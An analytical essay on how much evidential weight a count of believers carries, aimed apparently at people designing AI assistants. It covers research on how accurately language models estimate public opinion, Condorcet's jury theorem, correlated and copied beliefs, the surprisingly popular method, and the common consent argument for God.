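A general sense of what most people think can be badly wrong, so it is risky to rely on one where no survey exists. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) uses a 2021–2022 Gallup survey of 129,902 people in 125 countries. Worldwide, 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their income to help address climate change, but people believed that only 43 percent would. The gap averaged 29 percentage points across countries and was 44 points in Guinea.

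Part of the gap may come from people overstating their willingness to pay. They can tell an interviewer they would pay without having to do it, so the guesses may be closer to how they would actually behave. But the guesses were far too low as estimates of what other people *say* they support. An assistant should therefore be slow to accept a user's premise that "nobody believes that any more", or the many similar remarks in its training data.

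### Why text is a poor substitute for a count

A language model learns from text and doesn't observe believers, and how often a view turns up in that text depends on who writes, how much they write and how often others copy it. Let *N* be the number of people who hold a view, *w* the average number of pages each of them writes in support of it, and *c* the average number of copies of each page in the training data. The view's share of the supporting text on the question is then

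*N* × *w* × *c*, divided by the sum of the same product for every view.

This equals the view's share of people only if *w* × *c* is the same for every view, which is very unlikely. Suppose that 95 percent of people think eating meat is permissible and 5 percent think it is wrong. Few people write in defense of eating meat, so suppose that each member of the minority writes 30 times as much on the subject as each member of the majority. With equal copying, the minority supplies (5 × 30) / (5 × 30 + 95 × 1), or about 61 percent of the text.

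Copying can distort the estimate just as much. If 500 websites reprint a press release, they add 500 pages without adding any believers. Developers commonly remove duplicates before training, but paraphrases and quotations are harder to catch. Much of the text about a view also comes from its opponents or from outsiders. In *silicon sampling*, a model stands in for survey respondents. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) points out that naming a country can move a model's output either towards the attitudes surveys measure there or towards what people say about the country.

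Language adds a further bias, because some languages have far more text online than others. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that OpenAI's GPT-4o made errors about societies' values more than five times as often for languages with few digital resources as for those with many.

Training text includes survey reports, so a model may have memorized Pew's figure. A memorized count is much better than one inferred from how often a view comes up, but it may be old. *ChronoCulture* (2026) compared models' undated estimates of public opinion with surveys from different years. The estimates matched the newest survey more often than any other single survey, but every model's estimates matched older surveys on more than half of the questions. The age of a count matters a lot on some subjects, such as religion in the United States, where Hackett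 and colleagues estimate that the Christian share of the population fell from 78.3 percent in 2010 to 64.0 percent in 2020.

### How well models estimate opinion across countries

Recent tests have had mixed results. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday scenarios, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in a particular setting, and compared the estimates with ratings from more than 25,000 people. All four models estimated differences between societies that were, on average, less than half their real size. The models were also poor at telling which societies were stricter. The correlation between their estimates and the ratings averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would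 be a perfect match.

When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to how they described the United States, and for the fourth model the United States was second closest. An assistant asked about "most people" without a specified country may therefore give an answer based on how it describes Americans.

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs. These questions are closer to contested claims than questions about everyday manners are. The tests covered 13 combinations of country and language and compared three prompts: saying that the user came from the country, asking the model to answer as someone from it, and asking the model to predict what someone from it would answer. Asking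 for a prediction worked best for three of the four models. GPT-5.4's average distance from real opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.336 when the prompt mentioned the user's country and 0.270 when it asked for a prediction. Some distance was unavoidable because the model had to pick one option, while the public's answers were spread over several.

The models did best on religion, including belief in God, and worst on matters such as trust in institutions and the fairness of elections. This is encouraging for an assistant that has to say how common belief in God is in Jordan or Britain, but less so for finer distinctions. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared smaller models with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories, and found that the models matched broad social opinion fairly well but misrepresented religious views, especially those of minorities. A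 model can correctly rank Jordanians as more devout than Britons and still describe the beliefs of Christians in India poorly.

Even the language of the question can change a model's estimate of how many people hold a view. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine older open models on 59 countries in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*. One survey question asks people to choose between freedom and security, and 90 percent of Jordanians choose security. When asked in English to answer as a Jordanian, Qwen2.5-72B put all its probability on freedom, which is what most Americans choose. When asked in Arabic, it put 79 percent on security.

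Jian and colleagues also gave the models real results from related survey questions, which made most of them more accurate and narrowed the differences between countries. A sensible rule for drafters is to have the assistant look up a survey whenever the number matters and give the survey's year, population and wording along with the result. If it finds no survey, it should say it doesn't know how many people hold the view.

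## Working out what a head count is worth as evidence

Suppose an assistant finds a good survey in which 60 percent of people accept the claim a user is asking about. Whether that should change the assistant's confidence depends on why other people's beliefs are evidence. Kelly (2011) gives two reasons in *Consensus Gentium*. First, other people may know things that you don't, so their beliefs give you indirect access to their evidence. If you think the recycling goes out tomorrow but all your neighbours have put their bins out this morning, you should probably put yours out too. Second, even if you have all the same evidence, you may have misjudged it. If the rest of the class wrote a different answer from yours in Hunt's chemistry exam, you probably did.

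Kelly also describes a consensus that provides no evidence. In the example, you have framed the butler for a crime so well that everyone else reasonably believes he is guilty. Their agreement gives you no reason to believe it, because you know they would believe it whether or not it were true. People's belief in a claim is evidence for it only if they would be less likely to believe it if it were false, and we can use probability theory to quantify that difference.

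### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published the oldest result of this kind in 1785. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, called the voter's *competence*, and that *p* is more than one half. He also assumed *independence*, meaning that one voter's being right makes it neither more nor less likely that another is right. If people also vote for what they believe, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

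If three voters are each independently right 60 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time, more often than any one voter. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

If each voter is right only 51 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 58 percent of the time. The advantage grows with the size of the group. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that the majority in a group of 100,000 such voters would be right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. The votes are like tosses of a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time. Tails may well be ahead after a hundred tosses, but almost certainly won't be after a hundred thousand.

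Crowds are sometimes very accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a competition to guess the weight of an ox at a 1906 cattle fair, which the scientist Francis Galton studied. The middle guess was within 0.8 percent of the true weight. The conditions favored accuracy, since people wrote their guesses down separately and could all see the ox.

Condorcet's theorem has become important to *epistemic democracy*, the view that voting is justified partly because it tends to find correct answers. List and Goodin (2001) write in *Epistemic Democracy* that epistemic democrats want democracy to "track the truth", whereas others value it for being fair, and one can want both. Even supporters of the epistemic view disagree about the theorem's place in it. The philosopher David Estlund, for example, defends an epistemic account of democracy but rejects Condorcet's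 assumption about competence.

Even a successful defence of epistemic democracy would not show that an assistant should believe what most people believe. It would show that majorities make better decisions than kings or committees, which they could do while still being wrong about many things. A vote may also give a law authority without making it right. An assistant asked whether humans evolved needs to estimate how probable the claim is, given how many people accept it, rather than decide who should rule.

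### From a count to a change in odds

Condorcet's theorem gives the chance, before anyone has voted, that the majority will be right. An assistant instead has to work out what is true from how people have already voted. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, solves this problem with Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A claim with a probability of 75 percent has odds of 3 to 1. To update, you multiply the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Under Condorcet's assumptions, a person accepts a true claim with probability *p* and a false one with probability 1 − *p*. Each person who accepts the claim therefore multiplies the odds by *p* / (1 − *p*), and each person who rejects it divides them by the same amount.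 If *a* people are for the claim and *b* are against it,

new odds = old odds × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(*a* − *b*).

At a competence of 0.51, one person's opinion multiplies the odds by only 0.51 / 0.49, or about 1.04. A lead of 100 people multiplies them by about 55. That would raise a claim from 50 percent to 98 percent, but a claim that started at 1 in 1,000 would rise to only about 5 percent. List points out that Condorcet's own formula left out the starting probability.

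The formula contains the lead, *a* − *b*, but not the share of people who accept the claim. List illustrates this with two juries, one that votes 12 to 0 for guilty and another that votes 507 to 493. If all the jurors are equally competent and independent, the divided jury provides stronger evidence, though most people would trust the unanimous one more. Each vote for innocence cancels one vote for guilt, so the divided jury has a lead of 14, compared with 12 for the unanimous jury. At a competence of 0.6, the unanimous verdict multiplies the odds of guilt by about 130 and the divided one by about 290.

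For very large crowds, the formula gives absurd results. Suppose two billion people have an opinion on a claim, and 50.1 percent of them believe it. Believers then lead by four million. If each person has a 51 percent chance of being right, that lead multiplies the odds that the claim is true by a number with about 69,500 digits. Even if the chance were only 50.0001 percent, the multiplier would be about nine million. If a few million people then changed their minds and reversed the split, an assistant using the formula would go from near certainty that the claim was true to near certainty that it was false.

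The split is itself a sign that the assumptions are wrong. If two billion people answered independently and each had a 51 percent chance of being right, the share who were right would almost certainly be within a few thousandths of a percentage point of 51 percent. Splits of 50.1 to 49.9 or 60 to 40 would practically never happen. Real opinion polls produce splits of every size, so Condorcet's model can't be a good description of the people who answer them.

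One of its unrealistic assumptions is that people are as good at recognising a true claim as they are at recognising a false one. List shows that without this assumption, the lead is no longer decisive. Suppose jurors vote guilty 70 percent of the time when the defendant is guilty and 40 percent of the time when the defendant is innocent, so they are right more often than not in both cases. A vote of 507 to 493 for guilty is then overwhelming evidence of *innocence*, because a guilty defendant should get around 700 guilty votes and an innocent one around 400, and 507 is closer to 400.

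I think that is the most useful result for anyone interpreting a poll.

A large majority for a claim is strong evidence only if the majority would have been smaller had the claim been false. People may lean towards a comforting or flattering belief whether or not it is true, in which case even a large majority is weak evidence for it, and a slim majority may be evidence against it.

### When people's errors are linked

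Independence is a much stronger condition than it sounds, because people's errors can be linked even if they never meet. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a group of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming, and keeps them apart so they can't influence one another. But the economists all read the same reports, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and they all learned the same theories for interpreting them. If one of them is wrong, the others probably are too. Causes unrelated to the evidence, such as weather that gives everyone a headache, would also link their errors.

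Believers in a contested claim often share far more than that, including parents, schools, scriptures, newspapers and now AI assistants. A rough formula shows how much such links reduce the value of a crowd. Let *r* be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two always err together. When *n* people's errors are all correlated to this degree, chance variation in their average answer is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large as it would be if they were independent. The crowd is therefore about as informative as a smaller crowd of

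*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent people. This is its *effective number* of voices.

Even a very weak correlation greatly reduces what a head count is worth. If *r* is 0.01, a hundred people are worth about 50 independent voices, and a thousand are worth about 91. A million people and two billion people are both worth just under 100. The effective number never exceeds 1/*r*, however large the crowd gets.

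The table shows how a 60–40 split in a huge crowd changes the odds that the majority is right, at three levels of correlation and three of competence.

| Correlation | Effective voices | Effective lead | Multiplier at competence 0.51 | Multiplier at 0.6 | Multiplier at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 | 2.25 | 1/2.25 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 20 | 2.2 | about 3,300 | about 1/3,300 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 200 | about 3,000 | about 10³⁵ | about 1/10³⁵ |

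Once a crowd is large, its value as evidence depends far less on its size than on how competent its members are and how strongly their errors are linked. An opinion poll measures neither competence nor this link. If people are right only 40 percent of the time on a kind of yes-or-no question, a majority believing a claim of that kind is evidence against it. To find out whether people are right 60 percent of the time or 40, you would need to know how often they have been right about similar questions. For questions like whether a god exists or whether eating meat is wrong, there is no agreed list of similar questions with known answers.

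The formula is an approximation, partly because it treats every pair of people as equally linked. Real populations consist of groups whose members resemble one another much more than they resemble outsiders. If a country has ten communities and everyone in each community always agrees, it has at most ten independent opinions, however large the communities are.

Linked errors also explain why complete agreement can be suspicious. Warman and De Brasi's *Religious Belief and the Wisdom of Crowds*, which uses Condorcet's theorem to defend an argument for God's existence, gives the example of an authoritarian leader who wins 100 percent of the vote. It is far more likely that someone rigged the election than that everyone loves the leader.

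Suppose people judge a claim independently and are right 60 percent of the time, but there is a 1 percent chance that something unrelated to the truth has made them all say yes. If five people all say yes, that multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 4.3. With ten people the factor falls to about 1.6, and with twenty it is barely above 1, compared with about 3,300 without that 1 percent chance. Twenty people judging independently would so rarely all say yes that the unrelated cause is the most likely explanation.

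### Whether copied opinions count at all

Philosophers disagree about whether a copied opinion can add any evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and argues that the followers' agreement is worth nothing once you know the guru's opinion. Let *X* be the guru's belief in a claim *H*, and let *Y* be a follower's belief in it. The likelihood ratio for both beliefs together is

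[P(*X* given *H*) / P(*X* given not-*H*)] × [P(*Y* given *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* given *X* and not-*H*)].

The left-hand bracket is what the guru's opinion is worth alone. The right-hand bracket is the follower's chance of agreeing when the guru is right, divided by their chance of agreeing when the guru is wrong. A slavish follower is certain to agree in both cases, so the bracket equals 1 and the follower adds no evidence. A follower who agrees 80 percent of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong, also adds none. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Followers add evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong, perhaps because they saw the event themselves or looked hard for flaws in the guru's reasons.

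A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Goldman assumes that creation scientists depend more heavily on their opinion leaders than evolutionary scientists do, and says a non-expert would then not be justified in trusting the creation scientists more, even if they were the larger group. Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested to Goldman that we should treat people's opinions as independent until we have reason to think otherwise. Goldman rejects this because people who work in the same field often share an influence. An assistant has even more reason to reject it, since most people learn their religion and much of their politics from those around them.

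Coady (2006) agrees in *When experts disagree* that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but denies that dependent opinions never add evidence. Coady argues that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unconvincing. Coady thinks this matters for rumours, which Goldman had used as an example of worthless repetition. A repeated rumour could gain credibility because people don't pass on everything they hear. Suppose your neighbour repeats 60 percent of the true rumours that reach her and 30 percent of the false ones. Hearing her repeat a rumour you already heard from its original source then doubles the odds that it is true, even though she has no other source. Goldman's formula gives the same answer, because she discriminates between true and false rumours. So at least in this case, how much a repetition adds depends on how critically people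 repeat things, which is an empirical question and varies a lot.

Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013, arguing that we don't need a principle that dependent opinions count for nothing. *Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019) explains her argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad first checked the answer, or at least considered whether Beth was good at logic, his agreement is some evidence that she is right. If he copied blindly, his opinion is worthless, but Lackey thinks this is because he was irrational, not because he depended on Beth.

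Barnett replies with a case in which nobody is irrational and nobody copies. Dawn can tell the sex of a chicken from how it moves its head, and millions of other people can tell from how it struts. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says that a particular chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. You should think the chicken equally likely to be male or female, because the millions all use the same method, so knowing what one of them thinks tells you what the rest think.

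Barnett concludes that the value of a second person's agreement depends on how predictable it was. If you could have been certain of it beforehand, it adds nothing. If two people are each right five times out of six, hearing a claim from one of them should make you about 83 percent confident in it. The second person's agreement should raise that to about 96 percent if it is independent (the odds go from 5:1 to 25:1), but leave it at 83 percent if they always copy the first. Your confidence can rise above 96 percent if the two are good at different things and so rarely make the same mistake.

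Barnett admits that some unpredictable opinions are worthless too. Suppose Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless it lands on six, in which case he writes the opposite. You can't be certain what he will write, but once you know Beth's answer, you learn nothing from his except how the die landed. Goldman's test deals with this case directly, because Chad is just as likely to agree with Beth when she is wrong as when she is right.

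The reply to Lackey seems correct, and it suggests that an assistant could ask of any large group of believers whether their beliefs could have been predicted from what their parents or leaders taught, whether or not those beliefs were true. The more confident the prediction, the less the number of believers matters. Barnett's point about different skills is also useful. When religious and secular biologists agree that humans evolved, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among the same number of biologists from either group alone, because it is hard to think of a bias that would mislead both groups in the same way.

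### How shared evidence limits a crowd

Even if nobody copies anybody, a crowd can't be much more reliable than the evidence its members share. Dietrich and Spiekermann show this by distinguishing easy problems, which each person will probably get right, from difficult ones, which each person will probably get wrong because of misleading evidence or mistaken assumptions.

Suppose half of all problems are easy and people get them right 99 percent of the time, while the other half are difficult and people get them right 49 percent of the time. One person chosen at random is right 74 percent of the time. A huge crowd is almost always right about the easy problems and almost always wrong about the difficult ones, so it is right only 50 percent of the time, less often than one person.

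That example is deliberately extreme. Dietrich and Spiekermann think people usually find more problems easy than difficult, and they formalize this by assuming that a competence of 0.6 is at least as common as one of 0.4, a competence of 0.8 at least as common as one of 0.2, and so on. Under this assumption larger groups do better on average, as Condorcet thought, but they don't approach certainty. If 80 percent of problems are easy and 20 percent are difficult, the majority's chance of being right approaches 80 percent as the group grows. If the majority's mistakes are as likely in one direction as the other, learning that it believes a claim multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 4. That is far smaller than a number with 69,500 digits, and it doesn't change when the crowd grows from a million people to a billion.

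This limit might not apply if each new member of a crowd brought new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient. Even then, something unusual about the patient's body might make every test inaccurate. People who read the same scripture or watch the same news add only interpretations of the same evidence.

People need not avoid discussing a question to stay independent. Discussion links their errors, but it also gives them evidence and arguments they would otherwise have missed. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that it can therefore make a group more reliable, as can education. Discussion can also spread mistakes, but a belief that has survived years of open argument may deserve more confidence than one that the same number of people formed independently.

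Shared evidence can also be counted twice. John Stuart Mill thought that other people's opinions were only second-hand evidence, and that a thinker should look for the reasons behind them. Kelly objects that thinkers can misjudge those reasons, so other people's conclusions remain a useful check. Both points apply to an assistant. On human evolution, it can draw on research into fossils and genes, and few people who answer a poll have any evidence beyond that research, so their number should hardly change its confidence. But if a user asks whether a mountain road floods in spring, reports from a few hundred people who live nearby may be the best evidence available.

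### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Pollsters usually ask people only what they think. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Dražen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy showed that a second question can recover knowledge that a majority vote would miss. In their *surprisingly popular* method, they ask people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

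One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent say yes and expect 80 percent of people to agree. The other 40 percent know about Harrisburg but also know it is obscure, so they expect 70 percent to say yes. The average prediction is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 = 76 percent. Only 60 percent said yes, so "no" is more popular than people expected, and the method correctly chooses it.

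Now suppose people are asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. Again 60 percent say yes, and they expect 60 percent to say so. The 40 percent who say no have never heard that it is, and they assume that most other people haven't either, so they expect only 40 percent to say yes. The average prediction is 52 percent, which is less than 60, so the method correctly chooses "yes". A head count gives the same result for both questions, but the predictions can be used to tell them apart, because people who know an obscure fact often also know why others will get it wrong.

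Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks and whether skin lesions were malignant, with dermatologists answering the last group. It made about 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote and about 24 percent fewer than a vote weighted by people's confidence, which is a real improvement but leaves most of the errors in place.

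An assistant could rarely use the method, because few surveys ask for predictions. The climate survey that Powdthavee and Geiger used did ask for them, but its question was whether people would give up some of their income, which has no correct answer for a crowd to know.

The method is also risky on contested claims, where people may misjudge how common a view is for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Pew found that 17 percent of Americans reject human evolution. If Americans guessed on average that only 10 percent do, creationism would be surprisingly popular and the method would choose it, even though the result would show only that many Americans don't know many creationists.

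## Belief in God as a test case for counting believers

For more than two thousand years, people have argued that God probably exists because so many people believe it. Philosophers call this the argument from *common consent*, or *consensus gentium* (Latin for "agreement of the peoples"). It is a good test of how much evidence the number of believers provides, because the majority is very large and there is no established answer to check the belief against.

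### From Cicero to the modern revival

In Plato's *Laws*, the character Clinias offers the belief of all mankind, Greek and barbarian, as proof that the gods exist. Meierding (1998), in *The Consensus Gentium Argument*, traces the argument to the Stoics and to Cicero's *On the Nature of the Gods*. Cicero lists people's reasons for believing, chiefly the beauty and design of nature, but he treats the fact that they believe as settling the question, especially because belief has grown stronger over time.

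John Calvin added that God had implanted an awareness of himself in every human mind. As De Cruz explains in *Religious Disagreement*, this version infers from widespread belief in God that the belief is innate, and then infers that it is true because it is innate. Critics attacked both steps. Locke denied that the idea of God is innate. Hume cited travellers' reports of nations with no religion, and thought people first believed in gods because they feared a future they couldn't control. Philosophers eventually lost interest in the argument. Kelly notes that J. L. Mackie and Richard Swinburne don't mention it in their well-known surveys of the arguments for God.

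The modern versions of the argument drop the claims that belief in God is universal or innate. Kelly asks only whether a large majority's belief in God is significant evidence. An atheist could accept that it is and still think that the existence of evil outweighs it. On Kelly's account, a majority's belief supports a claim only if the claim's truth is part of the best explanation of why they believe it. A plausible rival explanation therefore weakens the argument even before anyone has found evidence for the rival, though Kelly doubts some of the famous ones, such as Freud's idea that belief in God comes from disappointment with our fathers as protectors.

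### A calculation

Suppose that widespread belief in God has a probability of 0.9 if theism is true and 0.6 if naturalism, the view that there are no supernatural beings, is true. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. If you start out thinking theism and naturalism equally likely, your odds go from 1:1 to 1.5:1, and your confidence in theism rises from 50 to 60 percent. If you start at 10 percent, it rises to about 14 percent.

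The next table keeps the 0.9 and changes only how well naturalism predicts the belief.

| Probability of widespread belief under naturalism | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in theism, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.85 | 1.06 | 51% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 49% |

The number of believers is the same in every row. The argument is strong if you think a godless world would probably not have produced so many believers, and worthless if you think it would have produced them anyway.

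Meierding, who first worked the argument out with Bayes's theorem, put the probability of widespread belief in God at 0.3 if God exists and 0.1 if not. This also gives a ratio of 3 and raises the probability of theism from 50 to 75 percent. The first figure is low because God might have other priorities than being believed in. The second is lower still because, without a God, people would have little evidence for one, and those who relied on divine help in a crisis would tend to lose out to realists.

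A second version divides the options into a benevolent God, a God who isn't benevolent, lesser gods only, and no supernatural persons at all. Each starts at 25 percent. With the likelihoods Meierding prefers (0.5, 0.35, 0.14 and 0.01), the probability of no supernatural persons falls to 1 percent. With figures for a reader who thinks people might well believe in God even if no God existed (0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4), it falls only to 17 percent. Meierding thinks 0.4 is too high, and rules out theories that religion spread because it was useful to societies, partly on the grounds that their inventors already knew how common religion was. Knowing that most people believe isn't enough to justify raising the 0.4, but scientists often devise a theory to explain something they already know and then test it on something else. Excluding all such theories may make naturalism look worse at predicting belief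 than it is.

Meierding's estimates of past belief raise another problem. He puts theists at no more than a tenth of the world's people in the time of Christ, about a third in 1800, and just over half by the 1990s. If a theist majority has a probability of 0.3 under theism and 0.1 otherwise, then the lack of a majority has probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9. Someone who ran the calculation in the first century would have lowered their confidence in theism from 50 to about 44 percent. Meierding treats the growth since then as further evidence for God, but conquest, missionary work and large families could all have produced it.

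### How well naturalism predicts belief

The most recent full defence is Braddock (2023), *Resuscitating the Common Consent Argument for Theism*. One of its two arguments starts from the principle that widespread belief in a claim is evidence for it unless something cancels that evidence. Braddock supports this principle by pointing out that most widespread beliefs are true, such as that the Earth has one moon and that humans have hands. However, these questions are uncontested because they are easy, and the fact that most people get easy questions right is weak evidence that they get contested ones right.

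Braddock's other argument compares likelihoods without assigning numbers. If naturalism is true, Christianity and Islam might easily never have spread, and religions without a supreme god might have flourished instead, so it is surprising that most people believe in such a god. It isn't surprising at all if a loving God exists and wants a relationship with human beings.

Naturalists can draw a reply from the *cognitive science of religion*, which studies the mental habits behind religious belief. One proposed habit is detecting agents too readily. For a hiker, missing a bear is more dangerous than mistaking a boulder for one, so evolution would favour people who see agents that aren't there. Such people might attribute a noise in the forest to a spirit. People also explain behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires, and they may attribute these to invisible beings too. Young children tend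 to think that natural things exist for a purpose.

De Cruz finds the evidence for some of these links weak. Several researchers have looked for a connection between over-detecting agents and religious belief and found none. A 2012 study found that people with autistic traits, who have more difficulty attributing mental states, were less likely to believe in God, but a 2015 study found no such link with religious belief, only a modest one with seeing purpose in nature. Even if these habits produce religious belief, they could just as easily produce belief in ghosts or ancestors as in one creator.

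The psychologist Ara Norenzayan tries to explain why powerful, moralising gods in particular became so common. As societies grew too large for everyone to know each other, people could cheat without being recognised. Groups whose members thought an all-knowing god was watching them would have cooperated better, outcompeted other groups and passed on their beliefs. Braddock replies that belief in karma could have had the same effect, and that Norenzayan doesn't claim to have found the only cause. This is fair, but a theory that makes belief in God fairly likely, rather than inevitable, is enough for a naturalist to bring the ratio close to 1.

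Two parts of Braddock's case are also in tension. Braddock argues that belief in God isn't merely copied, because the human mind naturally inclines towards it, and that naturalism predicts the belief poorly, because culture largely determines which gods people believe in and could have produced different beliefs. But a stronger natural inclination makes the belief less surprising in a godless world, while a stronger cultural influence makes it look more copied. Braddock answers that such an inclination would be more likely to evolve if God exists. That may be so, but the argument then depends much more on how minds evolved than on how many people believe.

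### Whether theism predicts more belief than there is

The figure of 0.9 for theism is also open to question. According to the argument from *divine hiddenness*, a God who wanted people to know him would have made his existence more obvious, so the hundreds of millions of people who don't believe are evidence against him. Matheson, in *The Common Consent Argument*, replies with an analogy. You hire a gardener to clear your weeds and come home to find only 60 percent of them gone. You expected better, but the gardener is still the best explanation for the missing weeds, because they wouldn't have disappeared on their own.

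Whether the analogy works depends on how likely the partial result would be otherwise. Suppose theism's 0.9 consists of a 0.5 chance of nearly universal belief and a 0.4 chance of a large majority with a sizeable minority dissenting, and naturalism's 0.6 consists of 0.1 and 0.5 for the same two outcomes. Only the large majority has occurred, so the ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and confidence in theism falls from 50 to about 44 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that "widespread belief" is too loose a description of the evidence. The same survey can count for or against God's existence, depending on how much belief you would have expected.

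Some theists answer that humans can't predict how widely God would make himself known, which Braddock offers as one possible reply. But anyone who relies on it also gives up the basis for the 0.9.

### Zagzebski's argument from self-trust

In *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth* (2013), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends common consent without asking what best explains it. She begins with the fact that you can't test your own faculties without using them. If you check your memory against what you see, for example, you are trusting your eyes. So you have to trust your faculties as a whole. By using them, you also find that other people have faculties like yours. If you rely on yours and refuse to rely on theirs, you must care more about your own faculties than about the truth.

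Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, concludes that another person's belief always gives you some reason to share it, though other considerations may easily defeat that reason. *Should We Grant Epistemic Trust to Others?* quotes the rest of the argument from Zagzebski's 2011 chapter. Zagzebski argues there that many believers give you more reason than one does, and more still if they came to their belief independently. The last step is that many millions of people have come to believe in God independently, even after a discount for believers who didn't.

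Critics mostly attack the step from trusting yourself to trusting others. Elizabeth Fricker argues in *Epistemic trust in oneself and others* that we have to find out by observation whom to trust and when. De Cruz quotes Fricker's comparison with someone who escapes a predator by crossing a rotten-looking bridge. Having had no choice about that bridge gives them no reason to cross others like it. Marek Dobrzeniecki, whose objections Warman and De Brasi summarise, adds that people's trust in themselves varies by subject. You should probably trust a stranger's memory of yesterday if you trust your own, but you have no reason to trust a stranger's reasoning about conditional probability if you don't trust your own. The existence of God may be more like conditional probability in this respect.

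Zagzebski's principle also counts atheists. If each believer gives you a reason to believe in God, each atheist gives you a reason not to, and you still have to decide how much weight to give each person's belief. The argument also applies poorly to an AI assistant. Zagzebski holds that reasons based on trust are first-person reasons, which don't combine with evidence in the ordinary sense. They may properly influence what you decide to believe about God, but an assistant that tells millions of users how probable a claim is should report on the evidence.

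### Inherited belief

Most believers learned about God from their parents and communities. Kelly considers this the best objection to counting believers as evidence, and says nobody would find the case for Islam stronger if birthrates in Muslim countries had been twice as high. A billion people who share a few sources may provide only as much evidence as a handful of people who reached the same belief independently.

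One reply from defenders is that peoples who had little contact with one another arrived at similar beliefs. De Cruz thinks religious diversity helps the argument, because people who disagree about so much are clearly not all copying one authority. New movements such as the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which Joseph Smith founded after seeing the religious variety around him in New York, suggest that some people do rethink the question. But the more varied religions are, the less they have in common. De Cruz describes their shared core as belief in supernatural agents, which is much broader than belief in one God.

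Kelly replies that belief in God persists. Adults could give up what they learned as children, but many don't, even after decades of experience. Matheson compares this with our belief that 2 + 2 = 4, which we also learned from others and have kept. But anyone who counts change would soon notice if 2 + 2 were 5. Persistence is evidence for a belief only if people would be more likely to abandon it if it were false. Meierding thinks they would, since unanswered prayers should gradually discourage belief, but admits that people may mistake a lucky coincidence for an answer.

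Braddock argues that believers, unlike a guru's blind followers, assess what they hear. Frank Sulloway and Michael Shermer surveyed about 1,000 Americans and found that 28.6 percent of the reasons people gave for believing in God concerned the design, beauty or complexity of the world, and 20.6 percent concerned experience of God in everyday life. Only 7.2 percent concerned upbringing. But these reasons are self-reported, and few of us can tell how much our beliefs owe to our upbringing. Even if we take the answers at face value, an assistant can examine the argument from design directly, so the number of people who find it convincing should hardly change its confidence.

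Kelly adds, against the objection, that if copying fully explained why people believe in God, Freud and Marx would have had nothing left to explain. That seems right, but the remaining question is why this belief spreads so well when others die out. Possible answers include that it is true and that it appeals to minds like ours.

### Nature spirits and near-unanimity

If a belief gains weight by arising independently in many places, another belief may gain more than belief in God. In *The Common Consent Argument for the Existence of Nature Spirits* (2020), the philosopher Tiddy Smith makes a parallel case for nature spirits. Matheson cites Smith's observation that wars, taxes, bans on marriage and the colonisation of continents helped to spread belief in God. Many peoples who had little contact with one another believe in spirits that live in rivers, forests and mountains, and no empire set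 out to spread that belief.

A defender of common consent could accept both conclusions, since the two beliefs are compatible and many people have held both. But most Christians and Muslims who like the argument would not want it to support river spirits too, so they need a reason to treat the two cases differently. If they say that people believe in river spirits because the human mind sees agents everywhere, a naturalist can say the same about God. They could instead say that belief in spirits tends to fade as people learn more about nature, but then they are relying on what informed people think rather than on how many people believe.

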